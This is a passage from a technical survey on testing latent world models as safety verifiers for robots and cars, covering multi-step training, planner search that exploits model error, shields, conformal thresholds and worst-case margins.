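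Training with noise makes the predictor ignore small deviations in its input, which could be a drawback for safety. If an obstacle changes the latent by about as much as the noise does, the predictor may learn to remove the obstacle too. Average image quality would barely change, so a tester would need an obstacle probe to detect this.

**Hierarchical Forcing.** Tang and colleagues start with a window of $K$ encoded latents. The predictor outputs the next latent at every position, and the window then moves forward by one, so that predictions gradually replace the encoded latents. After $R$ such rounds, the loss is

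$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \lVert \hat{z}^{(r)}_i - z_{r+i} \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{z}^{(r)}_i$ is the prediction at position $i$ in round $r$, and $z_{r+i}$ is the encoded latent for the same moment, counting from $z_1$ at the start of the first window. The model thus practices on encoded inputs, mixed inputs and finally its own predictions alone. Tang and colleagues compared it with one-step training and with a version that applies the loss only at the last position:

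| Training | Image quality after 20 predictions (PSNR) | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 15.5 dB | 61.4% |
| Several steps, loss at the last position | 23.8 dB | 68.0% |
| Hierarchical Forcing | 25.2 dB | 71.2% |

Most of the improvement in image quality came from training on predictions, regardless of which positions the loss covered. The same may be true of task success, because with 500 test episodes per row, the difference between 68.0% and 71.2% is only about one standard error. The image comparison used ten recorded trajectories, and neither image quality nor task success measures how often the success detector misread a predicted latent.

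### A loss for the predicate itself

Developers can also train the world model directly on the property that the verifier needs. With a probe $g$ and outcome labels $y$, they add a term for every step of an $R$-step rollout:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}} + \frac{\lambda}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \text{BCE}\big(g(\hat{z}_{t+r}),\, y_{t+r}\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the log loss for a yes-or-no label. If the rollout omits a visible obstacle and the probe assigns a probability of 0.5 to its presence, the loss at that step is 0.69 nats, however few pixels the obstacle covers. The same error might barely change the general prediction loss. The BCE term trains both the predictor and the probe, so it addresses both information lost in the rollout and the probe's misreading of the imagined states.

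*FeelWorld* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses losses of this type for a robot with touch sensors. Its world model predicts whether the gripper is touching an object and whether the object is slipping. The model trains on both labels at each step of four-step rollouts, with a little noise added to the latents. The tasks were gripping chips, gripping fruit and inserting a USB plug, with 40 test recordings for each task.

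In ten-step rollouts, the F1 score was 98.1 for contact and 83.4 for slip. Slip is close to a safety predicate because a slipping object may fall. It occurred in only 0.93% of frames, and the slip score is one of the few measurements of a rare physical failure on rollouts. The model missed 15% of the frames with slip, and 18% of its slip alarms were false. These false alarms occurred in about 0.2% of the frames without slip.

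However, Ma and colleagues give a single score for all ten steps, which could hide a decline toward the end. They also don't compare models with and without the rollout loss, so touch data and other design changes may account for much of the result.

Their slip loss shows why the output may need rescaling afterward. It weights slip frames at 0.95 and other frames at 0.05 to compensate for how rare slips are. When the true slip probability is 5%, the two weighted errors balance, so an output of 50% minimizes the loss. The score can still rank situations well, but a verifier that used it as a probability would greatly overestimate the risk.

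The main comparisons in these studies measured the following:

| Change to training | Study | Measurements on rollouts | Predicate accuracy by depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding the rollout | *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models* | Error of the decoded physical state at each depth | No |
| Noise on past latents | *Multiplayer Interactive World Models with Representation Autoencoders* | Image quality | No |
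| Noise on past frames | Jiang and colleagues | Image quality and task success | No |
| Hierarchical Forcing | Tang and colleagues | Image quality and task success | No |
| Contact and slip losses | Ma and colleagues | Image quality, task success, F1 for contact and slip | One score for ten steps |

There is good evidence that multi-step training improves rollouts, but no one has yet published how much it reduces the number of hazards a verifier misses at depth 10.

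### Shorter rollouts and new observations

The surest way to avoid errors deep in a rollout is to keep the rollout short. A verifier can check a few steps, let the robot carry out the first actions, and start again from a new image. Ma and colleagues' robot plans six steps, executes two and replans. The latents for the two executed steps are only one or two steps from a real observation, but the plan's score still depends on all six.

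A safety requirement may set a minimum horizon. A car traveling at 15 meters per second that can brake at 6 meters per second squared needs 2.5 seconds to stop, or 50 steps at 20 predictions per second. If the probe is reliable only up to depth 15, or 0.75 seconds, the car must slow to 4.5 meters per second to stop within that time.

Longer time steps are another option. The models from Singh and from Tang and colleagues cover five environment steps with each prediction. Doing the same for the car would reduce its 50 predictions to 10. Each prediction would span more motion and might be less accurate, so miss rates should be compared at the same time into the future rather than after the same number of predictions.

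During training, developers can choose where rollouts begin. Jiang and colleagues start some of them from recorded frames just before a decisive moment, such as a failed grasp, so the model reaches that moment after a few predictions instead of many. Together with their other changes, this raised average task success from 40.5% to 69.5%, compared with 50.9% for an earlier method that used the same number of real attempts. Developers could similarly train a safety value on rollouts that start shortly before recorded near-collisions. At run time, though, the verifier has to start from the car's current state.

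A shorter rollout helps with a hazard behind a blind bend, such as a truck, only because the next check will use a newer image. The car still has to approach slowly enough to stop once the truck comes into view.

### Comparing results before and after a repair

Changing the world model usually changes its latents, so the old probe may no longer work even on encoded ones. A fair comparison requires training a new transferred probe and a new matched probe for each version of the model, then testing both on the same episodes at every depth. If only the transferred probe improves, the new model's imagined latents are more like encoded ones but don't preserve more information about the hazard. If the matched probe improves too, the rollout probably preserves more of that information.

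Both versions also need the same amount of training. *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction* tested its new loss on a pendulum task with a quarter of the usual data. With the same number of passes through the data, the new loss raised the average return by 1,072 points. The advantage fell to 13 points when both versions received the full number of training updates, so most of the apparent benefit had come from faster learning.

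## When the verifier searches over actions and judges whole trajectories

A verifier that uses a probe accepts or rejects whole trajectories, and it often searches through hundreds of plans before choosing one. Either step can make the verifier's error rate much higher or lower than the probe's miss rate on single latents.

### Judging a whole trajectory

Suppose a plan counts as safe if the state is safe at every step up to depth $H$. The verifier takes the lowest output of the failure classifier $l$ along the rollout and accepts the plan if it exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

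$$\min_{1 \le k \le H} l(\hat{z}_k) > \tau$$

The verifier rejects a trajectory if any step has a low reading, so the classifier has three chances to catch a hazard that lasts three steps. If it misses each step with probability 0.3 and the errors are independent, it misses the hazard in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases. If the errors are fully correlated, it misses the hazard in 30% of cases. Correlated errors cause fewer false alarms, however. With a 1% false-alarm rate per step, the verifier rejects 14% of safe 15-step plans if the errors are independent, but only 1% if they are fully correlated.

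Errors within a rollout are usually correlated because the model computes each imagined latent from the previous one. If the rollout drops an obstacle at step 4, the later steps have no new observation that could restore it. The classifier also tends to repeat its mistakes, since neighboring latents are similar.

A tester can measure the correlation by comparing the miss rate for whole trajectories with the rate that independent errors would produce. Suppose the rollout loses the obstacle completely in 20% of cases, and in the others the classifier misses the hazard independently at each step with probability 0.125. The miss rate per step is again 30%, but the verifier misses 20.2% of three-step hazards. After one miss, the chance of another at the next step is 71%. Shuffling the errors between rollouts, separately at each depth, keeps the 30% per-step rate but removes the correlation, so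 the trajectory miss rate drops to about 2.7%.

The tester should also record which step had the lowest score. The verifier can miss a real collision at step 12 but still reject the plan because of a false alarm at step 3, in which case its verdict is correct only by luck.

### Shields that check many rollouts

Some verifiers sample many imagined rollouts from the same state. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a shield, a safety filter that checks each action proposed by the agent's ordinary policy. The shield samples $m$ rollouts from an RSSM, each starting with the proposed action and continuing with actions from the same policy, and checks whether each rollout stays safe for a set number of steps. It allows the action if the share of safe rollouts is at least $1-\Delta+\epsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the tolerated risk and $\epsilon$ is an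 allowance for approximation error. Otherwise a separate safe policy acts. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) applies the same rule to the discounted safety cost of each rollout, and can add a learned estimate of costs after the rollout ends.

Sampling many rollouts helps only with errors that differ between rollouts. Suppose an action always leads to a collision, and the shield accepts an action only if 95% of its rollouts look safe ($\Delta = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$). If each rollout independently fails to show the collision with probability 0.3, about 30% look safe and the shield rejects the action. But if the obstacle disappears in every rollout from 30% of starting states, the shield accepts the action in those states, however many rollouts it samples.

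*Do Androids Dream of Electric Fences?* (2021) introduced an early shield of this kind and notes that safety in the real environment depends on how faithful the learned model is. It also notes that one can reconstruct the imagined unsafe trajectories behind an intervention. These trajectories help testers inspect false alarms, but a missed hazard leaves no such trajectory, so testers have to execute the accepted plan to find it.

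### Searching for an acceptable plan

If a planner examines $N$ unsafe plans and the verifier misses each one independently with probability $m$, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-(1-m)^N$$

For 500 unsafe plans and a 1% miss rate, this is 99.3%.

Most searches include safe plans too, but the planner may not choose them. Suppose 100 of 500 candidates are unsafe shortcuts, and the verifier misses 1% of unsafe plans and rejects 5% of safe ones. On average it accepts 1 unsafe plan and 380 safe ones, so a randomly chosen accepted plan is unsafe about 0.3% of the time. A planner that takes the fastest accepted plan will pick a shortcut whenever one passes, which happens in 63% of searches if the errors are independent.

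This figure falls if the verifier's errors are correlated across candidates. If the verifier either catches all the shortcuts from a given start or misses them all, the planner picks an unsafe plan in 1% of searches. Similar plans probably share many errors, so the real rate should lie between 1% and the earlier figure. Measuring it requires testing the search itself.

A filter that checks one action at a time can have the same problem if the controller keeps proposing alternatives until one passes. If the filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each unsafe action, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of 50 unsafe proposals will pass.

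Some verifiers search for a violation instead, for example by trying many possible movements of a pedestrian and rejecting the plan if any leads to a collision. This selects for false alarms. If 500 rollouts are all safe and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the verifier rejects the plan 39% of the time.

Training a learned safety value also involves a search over actions, because every backup takes a maximum over them. Suppose a robot has ten actions, all with a true value of −0.5, and the estimated values have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The chance that at least one estimate is above zero is 39%. The highest estimate averages −0.04, and the backup passes this inflated value to the previous state. With fresh errors of the same size, the next backup would average about +0.42, unless the failure classifier's output for the current state is lower.

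Training a policy to maximize the value makes this worse, because the policy learns to choose actions whose value is overestimated. For their block task, Nakamura and colleagues trained a policy network to maximize the value of the predicted next latent. Comparing the value with its training target may not reveal the problem. Cao and Bansal tested a filter that makes this comparison, and its warning signal stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the slippery patch, because the value and its target came from the same wrong model.

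### Experiments with planners

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on search. They tested two common sampling planners, the cross-entropy method (CEM) and model predictive path integral control (MPPI), on three publicly released world models. CEM samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, which measures how far the predicted final state is from the goal. It then samples new sequences around those 30, and repeats this process 30 times.

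Tian and colleagues executed the current plan in a simulator after every iteration. On a task called Wall, in which an agent has to pass through a door, CEM's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout. They also counted the problems that some iteration had solved but the final plan failed:

| World model and task | Planner | Solved at some iteration | Failed by the final plan |
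|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | MPPI | 111 | 75 (68%) |
| DINO-WM, Wall | CEM | 122 | 64 (52%) |
| LeWorldModel, moving a cube | CEM | 152 | 25 (16%) |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | CEM | 104 | 15 (14%) |
| LeWorldModel, two rooms | CEM | 165 | 12 (7%) |
| DINO-WM, point maze | CEM | 50 | 0 (0%) |

These percentages somewhat exaggerate the harm from longer searches, because they compare the last plan with the best of thirty. In the cube task, the final plan failed on 16% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved, but the overall success rate fell only from 68% to 64%. The drop on Wall is much larger and harder to explain by chance.

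Tian and colleagues also measured how the search came to select for model error. They executed 50 candidates from a given iteration on Wall and compared their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates carried over to their true costs. By iteration 20, only 44% did, and the rest of the predicted difference was model error.

The model's predictions barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones. Among problems that CEM had already solved, the predicted cost separated the two with an AUC of only 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 in the cube task. The distance from the predicted final state to the training data did no better, with AUCs of 0.47 and 0.46.

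This study separates dynamics errors from reading errors better than most because it applies the same cost function to the predicted final state and the encoded real one. On Wall, the researchers traced the problem to the training data, where the recorded positions changed only half as much as the images showed. Further training on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. But the cost function measures distance to a goal, and the study has no learned safety predicate.

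Their fix is a small network that estimates the planned actions from consecutive predicted states and penalizes plans whose actions don't match its estimates. This raised CEM's success on Wall to 76%, but lowered it on some tasks where the search had caused few problems. It may not help when an obstacle vanishes from the predicted states, since the car's predicted motion can still match its actions perfectly.

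Planners that follow the gradient of the predicted cost have a similar problem. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes how they drive the model into latents that were rare or absent in its training, and proposes correcting the planner's trajectories and training the model on them. Policies that learn in imagination can also exploit the model's errors, and Jiang and colleagues warn that they may learn to pursue successes hallucinated by the world model.

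### Why random plans are a weak test

A model can be accurate on random actions and still mislead a planner. In *How Hard Is It to Confuse a World Model?*, Radji and Maillard (2025) altered the dynamics of a small maze model until a worse policy looked better than the best one. Random actions led to almost the same places in the altered model as in the original. The differences were concentrated at walls, which the agent could now pass through. Better-trained models took longer to alter this way, from 165 search steps for the worst to 1,506 for the best. A model learned from data won't necessarily contain such errors, but if it does, a test on random actions could easily miss them.

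*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a more general result for environments with finitely many states and actions. If policies can vary continuously and the model's ranking of them differs at all from the true one, some policy must look better than another in the model and be worse in reality, unless one of the two rates all policies equally. Such reversals may be tiny. To rule out large ones, the paper derives a safe planning horizon $H$, which is the larger solution of

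$$(H-1)(H-\varepsilon)=\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest error in the model's next-state probabilities for any state and action, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Up to this horizon, the model's total reward for each of two policies is within $\varepsilon$ of the real total. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a 1% error allows 3.7 steps and a 0.1% error allows 10.6. The formula covers discounted sums of rewards, so it doesn't directly apply to a verifier that uses the lowest score along a trajectory. As with the bound on compounding errors, a held-out test can't establish $\delta$.

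### Experiments with safety filters

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) reports a dynamics error in a world model of a simulated car. The car never entered one of the forbidden regions in the model's training data. When an imagined plan drove into that region, the model moved the car to a safe place in the next frame. A safety value trained on such rollouts rates entering the region as harmless.

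Their filter, UNISafe, treats a predicted transition as a failure when an ensemble disagrees strongly about it. They tested it on a simulated robot arm pulling the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 random starts:

| Filter | Failures | Neither success nor failure | Steps with an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Earlier latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
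| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The lower failure rate came with many more interventions. The comparison doesn't show how many of the remaining failures came from the failure classifier, the dynamics or the protective policy.

Mootz and colleagues tested filters with a CEM planner that steered a ball through a maze, with a block in a different place each time. They used random actions to set the thresholds so that each filter would accept 2% of hazards. On new random actions, the filter that used the planner's latent accepted 1.8% of all hazards but 15.3% of those caused by the block. At these rates, if half the hazards in a planner's proposals involved the block, the filter would accept at least 7.6% of the hazards.

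With the planner in control, this filter reduced the share of episodes ending in a block contact from 11% to 3%, and the share ending in a wall contact from 37% to 1%. But in 61% of the episodes with a reachable goal, the ball neither reached the goal nor hit anything. Contacts per episode therefore depend on both how often the filter stops the ball and how often it accepts a dangerous action. The filter read an encoded latent and a proposed action, so its misses didn't come from rollout errors, but the latent barely represented the block.

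Cao and Bansal ran 480 tests with a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. They tested four filters under each of three conditions, replaying 20 recorded failures and 20 successes each time, and counted how many failures the filter prevented and how many successes it preserved. When the camera images arrived late, the best existing filter prevented half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's filter, which becomes more cautious after wrong predictions. The disturbances affected the motion or the observations, so these counts don't measure how often the failure classifier misclassified a latent.

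### Testing the verdicts

In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behavior. All the accuracy figures they collected came from behavior that nobody had selected to fool the method. They argue that a run-time check needs a stricter test, because a single region of wrong scores is enough to make the check fail if a search can reach it. They propose counting false acceptances among the candidates that such a search finds.

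For a safety verifier, this test has five steps:

1. Run the complete verifier and planner from held-out starts, with the number of candidates and iterations they will have in use.
2. Save the rollouts that decided each verdict, along with their actions, scores and random numbers. For an accepted plan, these are all the rollouts that supported it. For a rejected plan, they are the ones that triggered the rejection.
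3. Execute the saved actions from the same real starts, in a reset simulator or on a safe test rig, several times if chance matters.
4. Draw random plans from the same starts, pass them through the verifier without a search, and execute them too.
5. Report the share of accepted plans that ended unsafe and the share of rejected plans that were safe, for both the selected and the random plans.

A plan chosen by search has already passed the verifier, so the tester can't calculate an ordinary miss rate from chosen plans alone. The tester can solve this by using starting states from which every plan is unsafe, because accepting any plan there is a miss. Each starting state counts as one case, even if the search examined 500 plans from it.

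The tester can use content labels and the encoded latents from the real execution to find the cause of each unsafe acceptance, as with single latents.

Accepting an action on the basis of a safety value means judging that the robot can still avoid failure afterward. The tester should therefore execute the proposed action and then let the protective policy take over. Mootz and colleagues labeled their data this way, counting any contact during the action or the braking that followed. Nakamura and colleagues started their simulated car from 250 states where an exact calculation showed it could stay safe. Their learned protective policy succeeded from 240 of them. From the other ten, a "safe" verdict would have been right in theory, but the car would still have crashed.

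*Rollback* (2026) shows how a test on known outcomes can look stronger than it is. It replayed the actions from eight failed robot episodes in a world model, five times each, and the reward model classified none of the 40 rollouts as successful. If all 40 were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false-success rate would be 7.2%, but counting only the eight episodes as independent raises it to 31%. The test is also weaker because the world model had been trained on these episodes and no search had selected the actions for high reward.

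### When unsafe actions can't be executed

A test rig can make some failures harmless, as with the tomato or a foam obstacle in front of a slow car, but it still has to produce the outcome the tester wants to measure. Nakamura and colleagues sealed the candy bag from the inside while recording risky lifts as training data for a robot policy. The seal made the lifts safe to perform, but a tester can't tell from a sealed bag whether the candy would have spilled.

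Recorded accidents provide another test without new danger. Replaying the actions that led to them shows whether the verifier would have rejected those actions, but it doesn't test the plans a search would find. The tester can also run the full search from moments when an accident was already unavoidable. Any plan the verifier accepts there is a missed hazard, and nobody has to execute it to find out. The car in the earlier braking example needs 18.75 meters to stop from 15 meters per second, so it will crash if a wall blocks the whole road 10 meters ahead and it can't turn away in time. Cases like this one are probably easier than average, because the wall is close and in plain view.

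For other plans, a tester can execute the first few steps, brake while it is still safe, and compare the imagined latents with the encoded ones. This can reveal an error in the dynamics before the dangerous part, but it can't confirm that the rest of the plan is safe. Wan and colleagues suggest scoring the results of optimization with judges that were not used during the optimization. An independently trained probe may catch a misreading, but it will also indicate a clear road if the obstacle has disappeared from the rollout. Detecting that the obstacle is missing requires a second world model or a simulator, and even these may share the first model's errors.

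If none of this is possible, the search has to be limited. Whatever the correlation between errors, the chance that at least one of $N$ unsafe plans passes is at most $Nm$, where $m$ is their average miss rate. Keeping this bound at 1% for 500 plans requires an average miss rate of 0.002%, and demonstrating that would take about 150,000 independent unsafe rollouts without a miss. With five plans, 1,500 would be enough. Both figures assume that the test plans come from the same distribution as the planner's candidates, so they don't cover a planner such as CEM that uses the scores to choose where to search next.

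## Setting a threshold with a stated error rate

A verifier's threshold has to allow for both the probe's mistakes on encoded latents and the further change in the probe's score when an imagined latent replaces the encoded one. A designer can assume the worst-case change, measure the probe's scores for real hazards on imagined latents, or track the world model's prediction errors while the robot runs. These methods support different claims about the error rate.

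### A worst-case margin

Suppose a probe outputs a safety score $g(z)$ that is positive for safe latents, and moving the latent by a distance of 1 changes the score by at most $C$, the probe's Lipschitz constant. If the imagined latent $\hat{z}$ lies within a distance $e$ of the encoded latent $z$ for the same moment, then

$$g(z) \ge g(\hat{z}) - Ce$$

A verifier that accepts only scores above $Ce$ therefore never accepts an imagined latent if the probe would reject its encoded partner. With $C = 2$ and $e = 0.1$, the threshold is 0.2. The margin doesn't catch hazards that the probe misses on encoded latents.

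The worst-case error grows with depth, so the margin must grow too. Suppose $C = 1$, the one-step error is 0.1, the model can amplify errors by 10% per step, and safe scenes have normally distributed scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The verifier then refuses 8% of safe scenes at depth 5, 34% at depth 10 and 88% at depth 15. A designer who uses the largest error seen in a test instead of the bound no longer has a worst-case guarantee.

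Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, derive a margin that doesn't grow with time. They use a latent barrier function $B(z)$, which is a safety score with an extra condition. Under the latent model, the controller must keep the score from losing more than a fraction $\alpha$ of its value in one step, so a positive score can never become negative. Let $\gamma$ be the largest distance between the model's next latent and the encoding of the true next state. In the real system, the score then obeys

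$$B(z_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,B(z_t) - C\gamma$$

If the score falls to $-C\gamma/\alpha$, the right-hand side also equals $-C\gamma/\alpha$, so the score can't fall further. The system stays safe if the latents of all unsafe states score below this level.

The margin stays constant because the controller encodes the real state at every step, so one prediction error doesn't feed into the next. A verifier that evaluates a plan 15 steps ahead can't observe the real states along the way, so it can't use the same margin for the whole rollout.

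Lutkus and colleagues simulated a car that had to keep a distance of at least 4.5 from another car, while an unmodeled disturbance could push it at a speed of up to 1. With $C = 1$ and $\alpha = 2$ (the example uses continuous time), the margin was 0.5, so they built the barrier for a distance of 5. The car kept the required distance even though the disturbance always pushed it toward the other car. They wrote the encoder and the latent dynamics by hand, so they knew $\gamma$ exactly.

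For a learned model of a pole-balancing cart, the constants had to be estimated on a grid of states. The corresponding stability formula gave a margin of 3.13, while the largest error computed directly along trajectories required a margin of only 1.93. The paper acknowledges that such estimates don't rigorously verify the system.

**A second margin for merged states.** A safety monitor can fail even when the model error is small, if the encoder gives safe and unsafe states the same latent. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrates this with a cart that must stay on its track while carrying a pole. The encoder keeps only the pole's angle and angular velocity. The pole's motion doesn't depend on the cart's position, so the model can predict these latents perfectly. In two runs with identical latents and actions, the carts left opposite ends of the track,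 one after 1.8 seconds and the other after 9.0. A monitor that reads only latents and actions could not distinguish these runs.

Mootz and colleagues therefore add a margin $D$, the largest drop in true safety between a chosen reference state and any other reachable state with the same latent. If the barrier never overstates the safety of the reference states, true safety stays above $-(C\gamma/\alpha + D)$. They estimated both margins for 60 small encoders, half of which they trained to keep the cart's position recoverable. True safety was 1 at the center of the track and 0 at its ends.

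The model error was a poor guide to which encoders were better, averaging 1.29 for those trained to keep the position and 0.96 for the others. The median estimate of $D$ was 0.03 for the first group and 0.80 for the second. At $\alpha = 4$, the two margins left a usable safe region for 29 of the 30 encoders trained to keep the position and for none of the 29 others that could be evaluated. At $\alpha = 1$, only 3 of the 30 had one. Yet all 59 controllers kept the cart on the track, so the lack of a usable safe region doesn't imply unsafe behavior. The estimates come from samples, and the encoders read the true physical state instead of images, so these results don't show that the method works for an image-based world model.

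### Conformal calibration on labeled hazards

Conformal calibration sets the threshold from the scores of real hazards instead of from the worst case. The tester collects 99 cases that ended unsafe, computes a hazard score for each (higher means more dangerous), and sorts the scores. For a miss rate of 5%, the verifier accepts a plan only if its score is below the fifth smallest of the 99.

To see why this works, add one new hazard from the same source. It is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, and the verifier accepts it only if it has one of the five lowest. The chance of this is 5%. In general, with $n$ calibration hazards and a permitted miss rate $\delta$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest score, where

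$$k = \lfloor \delta(n+1) \rfloor$$

This method requires at least 19 hazards for a 5% miss rate and 999 for 0.1%. It requires no assumptions about the shape of the score distribution or the quality of the probe.

The 5% miss rate is an average over all the sets of 99 hazards that the tester might have drawn. A verifier uses a threshold from only one of those sets, and that threshold's true miss rate has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. In one calibration out of twenty, the threshold misses more than 9% of hazards. To be at least 95% confident that the threshold misses no more than 5%, the tester has to set it at the second smallest score instead of the fifth smallest, so the verifier refuses more safe plans.

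The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 scores is equally likely. The tester has to freeze the world model and the probe before looking at the calibration hazards. Those hazards must be independent and come from the same distribution as the hazards the verifier is used on. For the maze filter described earlier, Mootz and colleagues took one hazard from each of 598 episodes and set the threshold at the 11th smallest score, for a 2% miss rate.

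**Calibrating on the right latents.** Encoded latents don't meet this condition if the verifier reads imagined ones. In the earlier one-dimensional example, hazards have a mean score of 2 on encoded latents and clear scenes a mean of 0. Calibrating on encoded latents for a 5% miss rate sets the threshold at 0.36, where the verifier rejects 36% of clear scenes. If the rollout loses half of the hazards, so that they score like clear scenes, this threshold misses 34% of all hazards. Calibrating on imagined latents lowers the threshold to −1.28 and brings the miss rate back to 5%, but the verifier then rejects 90% of clear scenes.

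Calibrating one threshold on hazards from all depths causes a similar problem, because the threshold could miss 1% of hazards at depth 1 and 9% at depth 15 and still average 5%. The tester therefore needs a separate set of hazards for each depth, all produced with the world-model checkpoint and sampling method that the verifier will use.

If a verifier rejects a plan when any step looks dangerous, its threshold can be calibrated on whole plans instead of individual steps. The tester takes the highest hazard score along each unsafe rollout and calibrates on these maxima, so the tester does not need to know how errors at different steps are correlated. The resulting error rate applies to unsafe plans with the same mix of lengths and collision times as the calibration rollouts.

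**Actions chosen by the planner.** A planner that searches for acceptable plans tends to select hazards with low scores, so its unsafe plans aren't exchangeable with randomly chosen ones. A planner that doesn't use the scores can also violate exchangeability if it encounters some types of hazard more often than random actions do, such as the block that the maze filter often missed. Mootz and colleagues leave the extension from random actions to planned ones for future work.

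To include the search, the tester can take starting states from which every plan is unsafe, run the full planner from each, and record the lowest score it finds. With 99 independent starts, using the fifth smallest of these scores as the threshold limits false acceptances to 5% for new starts of the same kind. This works only if the search doesn't depend on the threshold, because otherwise changing the threshold also changes the scores used to set it. Each refusal also sends the robot to states it might not have reached without the filter, so the tester has to repeat the test with the filter running.

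UNISafe also uses a conformal threshold, but for the disagreement between its ensemble's predictions. Seo and colleagues calibrated it only on familiar transitions, because they had no examples labeled as unfamiliar. The guarantee therefore limits how often the filter flags familiar transitions, but not how many unfamiliar transitions or real hazards it misses.

The threshold nevertheless worked well on a simulated car whose training data never included the forbidden region. The resulting safety value missed 5% of unsafe states and rejected 7% of safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 increased misses to 57%, while lowering it by 0.3 increased false alarms to 15%. Seo and colleagues could measure these rates because they knew whether each state was safe.

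### How many safe actions the threshold refuses

Conformal calibration can make almost any probe meet almost any target miss rate. Even a probe that outputs random numbers would meet a 5% target by rejecting about 95% of safe actions. The miss rate therefore has to be reported together with the false-alarm rate.

Some refusals of safe actions are unavoidable, because a filter can't separate safe and unsafe states that share a latent. Mootz and colleagues estimated how often this happens by dividing the latents into 100 groups of similar values and the actions into nine. They defined the overlap as the share of safe actions whose group also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per group must refuse at least this share of safe actions to avoid accepting any recorded hazard.

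The overlap was 96–97% for the latent that the planner used. Adding safety labels to the world model's training reduced it only to 94–96%, but a separate encoder trained on the labels alone brought it down to 44–46%. These numbers depend on the grouping. With 200 groups of latents, the overlap was 84–86% for the planner's latent and 37% for the separate encoder. The filters that Mootz and colleagues actually used can refuse fewer safe actions, because their classifiers can also separate cases within a group:

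| Permitted miss rate | Safe actions refused, planner's latent | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 4% |
| 5% | 20% | 11% |
| 2% | 30% | 16% |
| 1% | 40% | 21% |
| 0.2% | 67% | 28% |

The separate encoder has no advantage at a miss rate of 20%. It gains a growing advantage as the target miss rate falls, because the filter then has to reject every action that resembles a rare, hard-to-recognize hazard.

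When the planner controlled the ball at the 2% level, it reached 72% of the reachable goals with the separate-encoder filter, the same share as with no filter, but only 39% with the filter on the planner's latent. However, 6% of episodes ended in a wall contact with the separate encoder, compared with 1% with the planner's latent. Block contacts ended 1% and 3% of episodes, respectively. Some of the separate encoder's higher goal rate may come from taking more risks near walls. The test used 150 episodes in one environment.

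All of these filters score the encoded latent and the proposed action, so they are direct forecasters and have no transfer error for calibration to correct. Each decision covers five simulator steps and the braking that follows. For longer plans, a direct forecaster would need labeled outcomes for many more combinations of starting states and action sequences.

### Adjusting the margin from observed errors

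Calibration hazards may not represent what happens in use, for example if a road becomes icy. Cao and Bansal therefore adjust the filter's caution while the robot is running. After each step, they encode the new observation and measure its distance from the prediction:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat{z}_t \rVert$$

They then choose a radius $q_{t+1}$ around the next predicted latent so that the error should exceed it in only a fraction $\alpha$ of steps. The radius is a quantile of past errors, and its level $1-\alpha_t$ changes after every step:

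$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With the paper's values $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, the filter starts with the 80th percentile of past errors. Each error outside the radius raises this level by four percentage points, and each error inside lowers it by one. The level stays steady on average when one error in five falls outside.

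The filter then uses the lowest safety value within the radius, instead of the value at the predicted latent:

$$\bar{V}(\hat{z}_{t+1}) = \min_{\lVert z - \hat{z}_{t+1} \rVert \le q_{t+1}} V(z)$$

If $V$ is linear with Lipschitz constant $C$, this minimum is $V(\hat{z}_{t+1}) - Cq_{t+1}$, the worst-case margin with a measured radius in place of $e$. For a neural network, Cao and Bansal search for the minimum by gradient descent, which may not find it. They also cap the radius, because a very large one would include latents that don't correspond to any real state.

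If the next encoded latent lies within the radius and the search finds the minimum, $\bar{V}$ is no higher than the value of that encoded latent. The filter can then accept a dangerous action only if $V$ is wrong on encoded latents. This is an advantage over applying $V$ to a single prediction.

The formal guarantee is much weaker than it may sound. It concerns only how often the one-step error exceeds the capped radius. For a run of $T$ steps, the share of such steps is at most

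$$\alpha + \alpha_{\text{traj}} + \frac{\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha) + \lambda}{T\lambda}$$

in at least a fraction $1-\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ of runs. The terms $\alpha_{\text{traj}}$ and $\alpha_{\text{cal}}$ come from the calibration of the cap, and both were 0.25 in the robot experiment. For ten seconds at 15 steps per second, the bound is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.11 = 56% of steps, in at least 75% of runs. The observed share may be far lower, but the bound would allow every step before a collision to fall outside the radius.

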